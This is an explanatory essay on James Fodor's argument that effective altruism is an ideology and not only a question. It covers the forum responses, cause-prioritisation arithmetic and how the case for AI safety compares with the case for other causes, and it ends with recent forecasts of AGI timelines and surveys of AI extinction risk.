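# James Fodor's "Effective Altruism is an Ideology, not (just) a Question" and the Priority Given to AI Risk

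## What did Fodor argue, and what was he answering?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a body of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. People in it donate to charities, choose careers and run research institutes with that aim. Much of their debate happens on the EA Forum, a public discussion site where readers vote posts and comments up or down. In June 2019 James Fodor, an organiser in the movement, published an essay there titled "Effective Altruism is an Ideology, not (just) a Question". Fodor thinks effective altruists share an ideology they rarely discuss, and that it helps explain why so many of them worry about artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies.

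### Causes, and where AI stood in 2019

A cause area is a broad problem that people might work on or fund, such as global poverty, factory farming or AI safety. AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to human extinction. Most donors start with a cause they already care about. Effective altruists instead research the choice, comparing cause areas to decide where extra money or work would do the most good. They call this cause prioritisation. Their usual tests are importance (how large the problem is), tractability (how far effort would reduce it) and neglectedness (how little other people already do about it). Even when a problem is enormous, extra money may do more good elsewhere, because thousands of people already work on the problem or because nobody knows how to reduce it.

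Some people in the movement also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If future generations count, and there could be very many of them, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction looks very valuable. This is one reason AI safety ranks near the top of the movement's priorities.

AI's rank among effective altruism's causes in 2019 depends on whether one counts money or people. *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) estimated that AI received about $40 million of the $416 million a year in donations associated with the movement, or 10%, while global health received $185 million, or 44%. But among people who rated their own engagement at five out of five, AI made up 18% of the answers about what they were working on, more than any other area, and global poverty only 6%. Leaders at a 2020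 meeting that leaned towards staff of longtermist organisations put AI's ideal share of money and labour combined at 28%, against an estimated 13% at the time. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice within the movement, asked readers to treat its estimates as extremely rough.

The community's own survey shows a similar split. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, more respondents rated global poverty a top priority than any other single cause, with climate change second and AI risk third. But when respondents had to pick one broad area, the long-term future was the most popular choice, at 41%, and the more involved groups tended to rate AI higher. Fodor takes most of his examples from the movement's research institutes and large organisations, so he describes its most committed members better than its average donor.

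### An organiser from Melbourne

Fodor was himself part of the effective altruism movement. On his forum profile, he introduces himself as "a longtime student and EA organiser from Melbourne". His University of Melbourne page describes him as a PhD student who has earlier degrees in physics, economics and neuroscience and is passionate about effective altruism, "including causes such as global poverty and animal welfare".

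Fodor had also already criticized the argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity. His *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, published in December 2018, opened a five-part series on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In Fodor's reconstruction, Bostrom argues that someone will probably build a machine that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. The machine will then probably gain so large an advantage that nobody can stop it, take most of the resources within reach, and use them for ends that people don't share. If safety work has some real chance of preventing this, its expected value (the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability) is very high.

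His main objection is that "intelligence" changes meaning during the argument. Runaway self-improvement makes sense if intelligence is a single quantity that feeds its own growth. A machine that beats people at everything from science to persuasion would need the whole range of human abilities. A machine that sticks to an absurd goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips, is believable only if intelligence means just skill at prediction and planning, since a mind with the full human range would presumably question the goal. Fodor thinks no single meaning makes all three likely. One reader replied that plenty of brilliant and reflective people have held terrible aims, which seems a fair point against the claim that such a mind would question its goal.

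Fodor was already sceptical about AI risk when he wrote the 2019 essay, and he has remained so, publishing a post called "Against Credulous AI Hype" as recently as April 2026. The essay's argument doesn't depend on this scepticism, since someone who agrees with Bostrom about everything could still accept that effective altruists have an ideology.

### Toner's post

Fodor's essay answers Helen Toner's short post *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* (October 2014). Toner starts with two questions a newcomer might ask, which are what effective altruism claims and what you have to believe or do to be an effective altruist. She thinks these questions make no sense. They work for feminism, secularism, Islamism or libertarianism because each of those movements offers an answer to a question. Feminists hold that the sexes should be equal, and secularists that the church should have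 no part in government. She thinks effective altruism is instead a question, roughly "How can I do the most good, with the resources available to me?" Introductions to the movement often mention conclusions such as earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. Toner accepts that the question seems to lead to such conclusions but doesn't count them as part of the movement's core.

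She draws three practical conclusions. First, people should try to avoid calling themselves "effective altruists", because "I am an effective altruist" sounds like a boast that the speaker's selfless acts succeed, whereas "I am a feminist" states a belief. She suggests "aspiring effective altruist" and other alternatives, without much enthusiasm for any of them. Second, people should treat the movement's favoured causes as best guesses, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell revises its recommendations when the evidence changes. Third, when a newcomer proposes a different cause, members should ask about it rather than dismiss it, because they can honestly say that they want someone to change their minds.

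Toner made some concessions in the comments under the post. One reader agreed with her about conclusions but said that a method comes along with the question: count everyone's interests more or less equally, compare all the options with an open mind, stay humble, and use evidence and reason. Toner replied that she would include these in a rewrite, and that she had meant only to change the feeling and connotations around the movement, not to define it formally. Other readers objected more strongly that effective altruism does answer a question, which is what to do with one's life, and that its answer is "as much good as possible". One of them pointed out that feminism can also be framed as a question, since a feminist can take equality as given and ask how society falls short of it. Toner replied that the introductions she had linked to don't tell anyone what they "should" do, and that she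 loved the movement for being driven by curiosity and compassion rather than moralising.

### Questions, methods, answers

Fodor replied nearly five years later, and his argument depends on what "ideology" means. He defines an ideology as a set of beliefs and perspectives that shapes how its adherents see the world. He works out the details from the examples of feminism and libertarianism, both of which Toner had contrasted with effective altruism.

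In Fodor's sketch, feminists typically start from the premise that men as a group systematically oppress women as a group. They have a detailed theory of how this works in the family, the economy, the courts and other institutions. They ask how any event affects the status of women, and they give little weight to biological explanations of social differences. Libertarians start from the premise that individuals are free and equal and that governments overstep their proper role. They ask how any event affects individual rights, and they are unmoved by defences of state action on grounds of efficiency or equality. Fodor acknowledges that both sketches are simplified.

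From these he takes a three-part definition. An ideology favours some questions over others, brings particular theoretical frameworks for answering them, and as a result leads its adherents to favour certain answers and neglect others as uninteresting or implausible. The words "as a result" make this a claim about causes. If Fodor is right, people can reach a conclusion because of how they set up the inquiry, without ever having compared it with the alternatives.

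On questions, he grants that effective altruists ask the one Toner says they ask. He then writes out four others that people might ask about the same problems:

- What do we owe, as a matter of duty, to the very poor, to factory-farmed animals and to the generations after us? (This is the question of a deontologist, who thinks of ethics in terms of duties.)
- What would a virtuous person do to help them? (Virtue ethics.)
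- Which oppressive social systems cause the most suffering, and how can people dismantle them? (Marxist, postcolonial and other critical theories.)
- How should we structure institutions so that they properly represent the interests of all persons, or of all sentient creatures? (Contractarian ethics, which looks for terms that everyone could agree to.)

Fodor disagrees with readers who would say that these are just other ways of asking how to do the most good. He argues that people who ask the effective altruist's question rely on the assumptions that one can in principle compare the value of different causes, that maximising good consequences is of central importance, and that historical ties between helper and helped don't matter much. He doesn't claim that they all believe these assumptions. Suppose a Belgian donor is choosing between a charity in Congo, which Belgium once ruled, and a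 slightly more efficient one in Bangladesh. The colonial history would hardly matter to a donor asking how to do the most good, but it might decide the choice for one asking what Belgians owe and to whom.

Fodor says the movement relies almost exclusively on experiments, mathematical models and very abstract philosophical argument, and mostly ignores five other approaches. He thinks sociological theory could help explain poverty and social change. Ethnography, the close study of how a group lives, could show why people eat meat, or how safety norms take hold inside research organisations. Phenomenology and existentialism, philosophical traditions concerned with lived experience and the meaning of a life, might bear on which kinds of life are worth promoting. Historical case studies could inform estimates of catastrophic risk, though he concedes that researchers have used some on nuclear war.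 Regression analysis, a statistical technique for estimating how one quantity varies with others, could help with development policy and political reform.

Fodor gives little evidence for this part. He invites doubters to look through the publications of two Oxford research centres, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, but he gives no count. He also declines to say whether the movement's preferences are wrong, and objects instead to how little its members discuss them. He found a short statement of principles from GiveWell and a short section in the appendix to the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, and he infers that members chose their methods out of habit, before anyone had weighed them.

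Fodor's main example when discussing the movement's answers is the usual case for AI safety, which is that experts believe the problem is plausible, the possible harm is large, and little work is being done on it. He argues that much the same case would support work on resource depletion, the philosophy of religion and overthrowing global capitalism, all of which the movement had barely considered.

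### Five tenets, and what Fodor doesn't claim

Near the end, Fodor tries to list what the ideology contains. He calls the list his best guess and expects that others would make a different one.

He begins with naturalism, the belief that the natural world is all there is, or at least all that should affect our decisions. As evidence, he cites an online map of the movement's concepts, which had entries for the possibility of an infinite universe and for the argument that we live in a computer simulation, but none for the possibility that anything exists beyond nature.

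The second tenet is a utilitarian view of ethics, which aims to maximise good outcomes and judges an action by the difference it makes compared with what would have happened otherwise. Fodor traces this way of thinking largely to neoclassical economics. The third is that rational people reason in a Bayesian way, holding beliefs as probabilities and updating them on new evidence, with help from game theory and decision theory. The fourth is that the best way to approach a problem is to think about it very abstractly, build a model and, if possible, test the model by experiment, much as physicists do. The fifth, which bears most directly on AI, is that disruptive new technologies drive long-term change more than political or institutional reform does. Fodor says the overwhelming focus on technology at the top organisations makes this tenet clear, but he risks arguing in a circle, because he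 also wants the ideology to explain that focus.

Fodor doesn't say that effective altruists shouldn't have an ideology, or that theirs is mistaken. He thinks rational inquiry requires starting assumptions, and he leaves aside how to judge between rival sets of them. Nor does he say that AI safety is a bad cause or that his three alternatives are good ones. He says there may well be sound reasons to put AI first, but effective altruists don't generally discuss them. In a later comment he went further and called it a good thing that effective altruism is an ideology, "because it gives EA substance". He thought it would have very little to add to the world if it were merely a question.

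That leaves him closer to Toner than the two titles suggest. Both want effective altruists to stay open to changing their minds. Toner hopes that focusing on the question will keep them open, while Fodor worries that repeating "EA is a question, not an ideology" has come to let people avoid defending their assumptions.

Forum readers generally liked the essay. A copy of *Philosophy of effective altruism*, the forum's index of posts on the subject, stored on 3 September 2026, shows the essay with 178 points and 46 comments, and Toner's post with 307 points and 49 comments. Readers can cast strong votes that count for more than ordinary ones, so the points don't show how many people voted. Fodor was still making his case in February 2023, when he told the host of the Critiques of EA podcast episode *Is EA an Ideology?* (2023) that the community's favoured questions and frameworks may lead it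 to overlook other ways of doing good.

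## Do favoured questions and methods make a movement an ideology?

### The climate science objection

Climate science also fits Fodor's definition of an ideology, as a commenter under the essay points out. Climate scientists ask about the climate and not about metals, and they bring particular theories to their questions. They favour certain answers, such as that carbon dioxide warms the planet, and dismiss others as uninteresting (what warming will do to the value of someone's house) or implausible (that global warming is a Marxist conspiracy). The commenter mentions their own project, *Candidate Scoring System*, which the forum's archive lists under the username kbog. Kbog concludes that Fodor's definition covers nearly any system of rational inquiry. Even if all ideologies favour some questions, it doesn't follow that everything that favours some questions is an ideology.

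Another reader made the same point more gently, agreeing that effective altruism is closer to feminism and libertarianism than Toner had suggested, but asking which movement is at the other end of the scale. If every movement is about equally ideological, calling one an ideology isn't very informative. Fodor doesn't answer this in his follow-up comment, where he says he is "not much for debating in comments".

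The words "as a result" in Fodor's definition of ideology may exclude climate science. Climate scientists blame carbon dioxide because of measurements that could have come out differently, whereas an ideology's answers, on his definition, come from its choice of questions and frameworks. But this reading also requires Fodor to show that effective altruists' answers come from their questions and frameworks and not from evidence. Effective altruists also claim to be open to any cause, so an unexamined habit that narrows their search is a problem for them in a way that it isn't for climate scientists, who don't claim to have compared the world's problems and found theirs the most important.

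The essay's conclusion fits badly with this strict reading, though, because Fodor there counts the starting assumptions behind any rational investigation as an ideology. By that standard, climate scientists have an ideology too. Kbog replied that such assumptions are just priors, the beliefs a person holds before looking at new evidence. If that is all Fodor means, he and kbog disagree mostly about what to call these assumptions.

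### Moral aims and assumed facts

By Kbog's own definition, an ideology mixes moral claims with empirical claims that most of the movement takes for granted. Feminists who said "let's do whatever it takes to increase the status of women" wouldn't have an ideology until they also took for granted some theory of what keeps women's status low. This definition is closer to how people normally use the word, and it excludes climate science, which has no moral aim of its own.

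Kbog thinks effective altruism escapes this definition, but whether it does depends on which of Fodor's five tenets one considers. The utilitarian tenet meets the moral half of the definition. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019), a philosopher who helped found the movement, cites a 2017 survey of the community. Of the respondents, 52.8% leaned towards utilitarianism and another 12.6% towards some other view that judges acts by their consequences, while only 5.2% chose virtue ethics and 3.9% deontology. He warns that the sample wasn't random and that some people may have misunderstood the options.

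Bayesian reasoning and abstract modelling are rules about how to think, so they don't clearly fit either half of kbog's definition. But naturalism and the view that technology is important are claims about the world. If most effective altruists take either for granted, the movement is an ideology by kbog's definition.

The evidence on naturalism is thin and mixed. One commenter, who had run the Foundational Research Institute and then worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, knew of a dualist (someone who thinks the mind is something over and above the physical world) at the Global Priorities Institute. They had also heard more discussion of what would follow if certain religious views were true than in other mostly secular circles. The commenter thought that people close to the big organisations in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area were more aware of such assumptions than their published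 texts suggest.

Kbog also says that effective altruists would happily revise any of the tenets, except perhaps some kind of utilitarianism, if given good arguments. This is weak evidence, since plenty of libertarians would say the same about their views on the minimum wage. Another commenter notes that your own politics don't feel like politics from the inside. Kbog's definition depends on whether most members have examined these beliefs, and neither Fodor nor kbog offers survey data on this.

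### Technology or politics?

The fifth tenet, that disruptive technology drives long-term change more than political or institutional reform does, led to the best exchange in the comments. One commenter asked why Fodor assumed people held this belief without evidence. The commenter had been a "protest-happy socialist" as a teenager and changed their mind after reading about socialism's historical failures and the calculation problem, the argument that planners can't work out what an economy should produce without market prices. They also pointed out that 80,000 Hours had for years recommended working as a congressional staffer or member of parliament.

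A second commenter listed the events of the past hundred years that had probably most improved their own life: the defeat of the Nazis, the long peace, trans rights and women's rights. All had a large political component, and the last two arguably needed no new technology. The commenter asked whether this view wasn't also grounded in evidence.

The former socialist accepted that it was, but suggested that future technologies, such as much longer lifespans, could outweigh every past social gain. The second commenter replied that any such technology brings political struggle, for instance over who gets access to it and whether people may keep having children when hardly anyone dies. The former socialist agreed, but said that there would be much less to fight for without technology, so the effects of technology and political struggle multiply, and it is hard, for example, to talk about women's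 rights without talking about birth control.

If technology and politics do multiply each other's effects, neither is more fundamental. Doubling either one doubles the result, so a person deciding where to work should ask which is easier to improve, and the answer could differ between problems.

The former socialist can say what they used to believe and what changed their mind, so their rejection of socialism looks like a finding. But the evidence they cite doesn't support the fifth tenet. If central planning ruined economies, economic institutions matter enormously, which is closer to the opposite of what Fodor says effective altruists believe. To reach the fifth tenet as a finding, someone would have to compare the effects of new technologies with those of new institutions, and be able to say what result would have changed their mind. A newcomer who picks up the belief because everyone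 at the office already works on technology has only a presupposition, even if the belief is true. Kbog fairly objects that effective altruists don't need to repeat research that outsiders have already done, but somebody has to be able to point to that research.

One can also take AI very seriously without accepting the tenet. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities.

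Effective altruists' spending gives Fodor some support. By MacAskill's figures, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy spent $43 million on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and $28 million on biosecurity and pandemics. It spent $10 million on criminal justice reform and another $10 million on areas including land use, immigration and macroeconomic policy. So effective altruists did fund political reform, but they spent much less on it than on reducing the dangers of new technology.

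MacAskill uses examples like these to answer critics who say the movement neglects systemic change. He also offers a broader definition of the term: any one-off investment with a long-lasting benefit. By that definition, all work on existential risk and the development of meat substitutes count as systemic change. This broader definition seems too easy an answer, because the critics were asking about political and economic institutions.

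### Which methods do effective altruists neglect?

Fodor named five approaches that he said the movement neglects, but he is wrong about one of them, regression analysis, at least in global health. One commenter pointed out that GiveWell's recommendation of deworming charities depends largely on regression estimates from a couple of studies, and that development economists, who have heavily influenced the movement's thinking, routinely use regressions. MacAskill lists regressions, surveys and quasi-experiments among the ways of gathering evidence, and says it would be naive to rely only on randomised controlled trials. Fodor also suggested using regressions to study influence on AI and nuclear policy, but the commenter doubted they suit those subjects.

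Fodor also overstates how much the movement neglects history. The same commenter found at least ten case studies on Open Philanthropy's page about the history of philanthropy, only one of which concerned existential risk. Three of the six reports by the Sentience Institute, a research group in the movement, were also historical case studies. Open Philanthropy had given the Urban Institute $165,000 to produce more case studies, although this is less than a tenth of one percent of the roughly $281 million in grants that MacAskill reports for 2017. The commenter concluded that effective altruists underuse historical case studies but take them seriously when they come up.

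The same commenter mostly conceded the point about sociology and ethnography. They had never seen any sociological analysis in effective altruism, and agreed that the movement had almost completely ignored it. They said much the same about ethnography, apart from a recent forum post proposing an ethnography of effective altruism and a couple of existing studies, one of them about the London group. But these are studies of effective altruists, whereas Fodor wanted effective altruists to use ethnography themselves. The former director of the Foundational Research Institute also thought the movement underused qualitative methods, and wanted to see thorough interviews with AI researchers and government staff.

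Two people disputed even this part. One guessed that effective altruists use ethnography about as rarely as researchers in general do. The other, Kbog, pointed to Animal Charity Evaluators' work on social change, but mainly argued that most sociological theory isn't useful. For example, Kbog said that showing gender is a social construct wouldn't tell anyone how a government ban on workplace discrimination against transgender people would change quality of life.

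That is a real reason to prefer economics, and it counts against Fodor's suspicion that effective altruists chose their methods without thinking. But it also fits his account of how a favoured question leads to favoured methods. Kbog judges research by whether it predicts a policy's effect on welfare, and a sociologist might reply that the theory helps us see which policies to consider in the first place.

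Forum users later rewarded a related complaint. *Results from the First Decade Review*, from May 2022, announced the winners of a vote on the most useful and important posts from the movement's first ten years. The top prize of $1,500 went to Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead for arguing that people who favour interventions they can test in randomised trials miss the far larger benefits of economic growth. The post criticised one of the movement's preferred methods, but it used economics, which effective altruists already like.

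### "Question" as an aspiration

Many of Fodor's readers accepted the label "ideology" but still wanted to keep Toner's slogan. The first commenter under the essay agrees that Fodor is right by most definitions of the word, but thinks that asking "how can I do the most good?" keeps effective altruists away from tribalism and lets newcomers join without first agreeing to anything. Hardly anyone feels threatened by a question, as they might by an ideology that looks like an opposing tribe. The commenter advises putting the question before the ideology.

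The replies to this comment were less hopeful, though the two anecdotes in them don't prove much. One person reported "quite some social disapproval" for arguing within the movement that AI safety isn't an effective cause, and said that forum users tend to downvote posts that reject the tenets Fodor listed. Someone answered by pointing to a post of theirs that had 28 points, where the most popular comment asked for more of their work.

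By the time of the First Decade Review, admirers of Toner's post were reading it the same way. *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* won one of the $1,000 second prizes, and Fodor's essay won nothing. But the prize announcement called Toner's slogan "aspirational", a motto to keep members on track, and a prize-winning review of her post said that it describes what the movement aspires to be and not necessarily what it is. A footnote to the announcement goes further, saying that telling outsiders "EA is just a question" is "almost a motte-and-bailey", which means defending a bold position by retreating to a modest one when challenged. The footnote adds that in practice the community has focus areas, preferred approaches and jargon, which is very close to Fodor's complaint.

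One reviewer in the forum's *Reviews (All Years)* suggested that if the final selection included Toner's piece, it should perhaps also include Fodor's essay and the first comment beneath it. The reviewer thought all three got at something important but none was a great overall summary, and said they hadn't had time to reread them.

Separating the idea of effective altruism from the actual movement helps here, but people can misuse the distinction. Nielsen (2022), who has friends in the movement but doesn't belong to it, describes a habit he calls "EA judo". When a critic says effective altruists are wrong about bed nets or AI safety, they reply that the critic is helping them work out how to do the most good. Nielsen finds this one of the movement's most attractive features, but he also compares it to the way communists explain away each failure by saying it wasn't true communism. He thinks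 that if a movement keeps going wrong in the same way in practice, something is wrong with its principles too.

*Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends the move. It compares effective altruism to a building with the duty to help others at the bottom and worries about AI near the top, so someone who rejects the top floor still has to deal with the floors below. This is a good answer to someone who refuses to give to the poor because AI risk sounds silly, but it doesn't answer Fodor, who was asking how people in the movement came to worry about AI. The essay's author even replies "You caught me" to an imagined critic who complains that the essay conflates a specific flawed community with altruism itself.

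### What the idea itself commits people to

Even the bare idea of effective altruism is more than a question. Toner conceded in 2014 that it comes with a method. MacAskill defines it as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and then using the findings to try to improve the world. This definition is maximising and "science-aligned", which for MacAskill includes rigorous argument and theoretical models as well as data. It is also tentatively welfarist and impartial, meaning that effective altruists assume, subject to revision, that good consists in wellbeing and that everyone's wellbeing counts equally.

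MacAskill restricts what counts as "good" because, if any view of the good were allowed, a white supremacist could count as an effective altruist. But his restriction also excludes people who value art or biodiversity for its own sake, or give extra weight to their compatriots. He expects effective altruists won't work on correcting an injustice when they think something else would do more good overall. This supports much of what Fodor said about the assumptions behind the question.

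MacAskill nevertheless calls the definition "non-normative", because it doesn't say that anyone ought to do anything. He defends this partly by citing a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, in which 70% wanted a non-normative definition and 20% a normative one. He also wants people with many different moral views to be able to take part, and describes defining the term as a kind of engineering, in which public usefulness counts as well as accuracy. But leaving moral beliefs out of a definition doesn't remove them from the movement. *Clarifying the core of effective altruism*, a forum post by a sympathiser, calls the omission odd because, in practice, a shared belief in the importance of morality is a defining feature of effective altruists.

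Berkey (2020), in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, makes the most careful case that effective altruism has moral content. Berkey finds three core commitments in what effective altruists do and recommend: people's needs and interests give us strong reasons to help them, everyone's interests matter equally wherever they live, and we should use evidence to decide how to help.

Berkey then argues that effective altruists must also believe in an obligation to help. They criticise rich people who give to opera houses or who give nothing, and they would have no grounds for this without such an obligation. He considers a weaker principle, that it is wrong to do something much worse when the better act would require no greater sacrifice. But an opera lover who gave to a malaria charity instead would be giving up something they care about, so the principle doesn't condemn their donation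 to the opera. It applies only to donors who don't much mind where their money goes.

Berkey doesn't think that this turns effective altruism into utilitarianism. A person can accept all of it and still believe that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome, or that helping the worst off matters more. So Fodor is right that the movement's question comes with moral assumptions, but his second tenet describes a belief that many effective altruists hold but don't have to. Neither Berkey's list nor MacAskill's definition mentions technology, so someone could accept both and spend their life distributing bed nets. To prefer AI safety, they would need further beliefs about how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much their work could reduce the danger.

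## Does the usual case for AI safety support other causes equally well?

### One argument, four causes

Fodor thinks that the argument effective altruists usually give for AI safety would work just as well for causes they ignore. He puts it together from articles by 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, and calls his version a sketch and not a full proof:

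1. Most AI experts believe that AI with superhuman intelligence is possible, and that it has a real chance of arriving within the next few decades.
2. Many experts who have considered the problem have given plausible arguments that such AI could turn out very badly, perhaps even causing human extinction, and there are things people can do now to reduce the risk.
3. Very little work goes into reducing the risk.
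4. So the expected impact of working on it is very high.

Fodor then applies the same argument to capitalism. Many experts on politics and sociology blame the institutions of global capitalism for enormous amounts of suffering, oppression and exploitation. Plenty of people criticise capitalism, but few work on devising and implementing practical alternatives. By the same reasoning, the expected impact of that work is very high.

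His second parallel is about religion. A sizeable minority of philosophers believe in God, and a wide range of religions each have some very intelligent philosophers among their followers. According to many religions, people who don't adopt the right beliefs or practices will suffer forever or for a very long time. Religious institutions have a lot of money, but hardly anyone systematically weighs the evidence for and against the different religions. So the expected impact of investigating them is very high.

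The third is about running out of resources. Many scientists fear that population growth, ecological damage and resource depletion will be disastrous for future generations, and may even make civilisation unsustainable. Very few people study how best to respond, so studying it has a very high expected impact.

All four conclusions can be true at once, because "very high" doesn't mean "higher than anything else". An effective altruist could accept all of Fodor's parallels and still put AI first, but they would need a way to compare the four causes, which the short argument doesn't include.

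### The missing premise

Fodor's second premise about AI includes the claim that people can do something now to reduce the risk, but his parallel arguments about capitalism, religion and resource depletion include no such claim.

Ageing, an example from inside the movement, shows why the premise matters. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* attributes almost two thirds of the world's ill health to ageing in some way, and only a tiny number of research institutes try to prevent its causes. But many scientists believe that ageing is very hard to prevent, which 80,000 Hours counts as a major reason against working on it now. So under the movement's own method, being huge and neglected is not enough to make a problem high impact to work on.

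A commenter under Fodor's essay objected that it barely mentions tractability. The commenter guessed that many effective altruists had ignored or rejected some of these causes because they "seem less tractable at first glance". Fodor didn't reply to this. I think the commenter's logic is right, but a first glance is a weak basis for rejecting a cause. The sketch of the AI argument also only asserts that useful actions exist.

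The missing premise is easiest to supply for resource depletion, since people can already recycle, build renewable energy and fund family planning. To supply it for capitalism, someone would have to name an alternative and a way of getting there. Kbog, who had written at length on the subject, concluded that economic revolution would probably do more harm than good. If that's right, extra money for a revolution would make the world worse, however neglected the cause is. Gradual reform avoids this objection, but it would remove less of the suffering that Fodor's experts blame on capitalism.

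People can investigate religious claims, but it is doubtful whether they would find anything out. Philosophers have argued about God for more than two thousand years without agreeing. Rival religions also make opposed demands. Suppose religion A condemns everyone outside A, and religion B condemns everyone outside B. Converting someone from A to B saves them if B is true and dooms them if A is true. If A has probability *p*, B has probability *q*, and damnation is a loss of size *L*, the expected gain from the conversion is (*q* − *p*) × *L*. When the two religions are equally likely, the gain is zero, no matter how terrible damnation is.

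This doesn't refute Fodor, because he proposes investigating religions, not converting people. An investigation could be valuable if it widened the gap between *p* and *q*. But it needs a decent chance of doing so, which is again a claim about tractability. People who work on AI safety disagree about methods too, but they at least agree that they want to avoid human extinction.

If *L* is infinite, even a tiny difference between *p* and *q* gives an infinite expected gain, so religion has a higher expected value than any cause with finite stakes. Most people would take this as a reason to distrust the calculation, but longtermists should hesitate to dismiss it because they also multiply small probabilities by enormous stakes. Their case is stronger if the chance of an AI catastrophe is several percent than if it is one in a billion, although any one donor's chance of preventing the catastrophe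 is much smaller in either case.

### Which money counts?

Another commenter argued that none of Fodor's three causes is neglected. They estimated that each receives resources worth more than $10 billion a year, compared with tens of millions for AI safety. For capitalism, they averaged the effort put into devising and building alternatives over a century. For resource depletion, they counted recycling, renewable energy and family planning, but not companies' spending on resource extraction. For religion, they imagined totaling the hours that people disillusioned with their childhood faith spend looking for the true one, valued at a reasonable wage. The commenter accepted that good opportunities might still exist in these areas, but thought them much less likely than in a more neglected one.

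These are guesses, and the one about religion is especially generous. A person who visits a few churches and reads a little about Buddhism isn't doing the systematic research Fodor has in mind. If those hours count, so should the hours people spend reading and arguing about whether AI will kill everyone. The commenter has a better point about past work. People tend to take the best opportunities first, and a century of socialist experiments has presumably used up some of them.

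Fodor had already answered the objection that his causes aren't neglected. He pointed out that outsiders could say the same of AI safety, because companies and universities spend billions on AI research. Effective altruists would reply that only a small part of this money goes to safety. Fodor makes the same argument for his causes, since billions may go to religion and environmentalism, but very little goes to rigorous research on the particular questions he raises.

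This is a fair demand, but it makes the result depend heavily on how each problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. It recommends using the same definition to measure a problem's size and the money going to it. If Fodor counts only the money for rigorous research on alternatives to capitalism, he should also count only the good that this research would do, which depends on whether any country adopts the resulting proposals.

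### Could a safe AI solve the other problems?

A third commenter argued that if people manage to build a safe superintelligent AI, it can solve all the other problems on Fodor's list. The commenter thought this argument applied only to AI safety. Fodor didn't respond to this comment either.

The argument assumes that superintelligence will arrive, that safety work will make a difference to how it turns out, and that the other problems can wait until then. It also assumes that whoever controls the AI will want to use it on these problems. A critic of capitalism has reason to doubt this, since the owners of a superintelligent AI might be the people who benefit most from the current system. Some problems may also need more than intelligence. For example, if the evidence doesn't settle which religion is true, a smarter investigator might only confirm that nobody can know.

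People can make the same argument for other causes. A socialist could say that ending capitalism would make AI safer by removing the commercial pressure to build it quickly. A religious believer could say that God is a better problem-solver than any machine. Both claims are contestable, but so is the claim about AI, and an effective altruist would have to compare the probabilities of all three.

### Working through the numbers

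80,000 Hours has a formula for this kind of comparison. It divides the good that an extra dollar does into three parts:

- **Scale:** the good done for each percent of the problem solved.
- **Solvability:** the percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources.
- **Neglectedness:** the percent increase in resources for each extra dollar.

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra dollar, because the percentages cancel. Solvability is another name for tractability. Neglectedness is higher for fields with less money, because an extra $1 million increases their funding by a larger percentage.

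Suppose, for illustration, that completely solving either AI safety or a rival cause would produce a million units of good, and that a 1% increase in resources would solve 0.1% of either problem. Suppose also that AI safety receives $50 million a year and the rival receives $10 billion, roughly as the commenter on neglectedness supposed. An extra $1 million would raise AI safety's resources by 2%, which would solve 0.2% of the problem and produce 2,000 units of good. The same $1 million would raise the rival's resources by 0.01% and produce 10 units, so it would do 200 times as much good if spent on AI safety.

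Now suppose that Fodor is right that only $50 million of the rival's money goes to rigorous work on the question that matters, and that the scale of this narrower problem is still a million units. The extra $1 million then produces 2,000 units there too, and AI safety loses its advantage. Tractability then decides the comparison. If a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of AI safety but only 0.01% of the rival problem, the extra money does ten times as much good in AI safety, and the reverse is true if the figures are swapped.

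80,000 Hours would treat a tenfold difference as a close call, because it amounts to only two points on the scale it uses to score problems. It treats any gap of three points or less this way, and is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, or a factor of 100. The 200-fold advantage would therefore be fairly convincing, but only to someone who already accepts the $10 billion figure and the equal scores for scale and solvability. 80,000 Hours also says solvability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires predicting the future.

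### The premises in 2026

The first premise, about timing, looks stronger than it did in 2019. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports forecasts of its arrival from Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions. In February 2026, forecasters there gave on average a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, their median estimate was 50 years away. The 2026 dates were two years later than those forecast a year earlier, and 80,000 Hours has doubts about how Metaculus defines AGI, but both dates are well within Fodor's "next few decades".

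Estimates of extinction risk from AI depend a lot on who is asked. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these researchers with the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, whose median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The audience was asked a slightly different question more than two years later, but they had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk.

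The same kind of selection affects Fodor's second premise, which relies on "experts who have considered the problem". People who already worry about AI are more likely to spend years considering it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one group of forecasters as, roughly, junior AI professionals with views fairly common in the AI safety community. Three quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. The broader survey is better evidence of what AI researchers as a whole believe, and its figure of 5% is still a very high chance of such an outcome.

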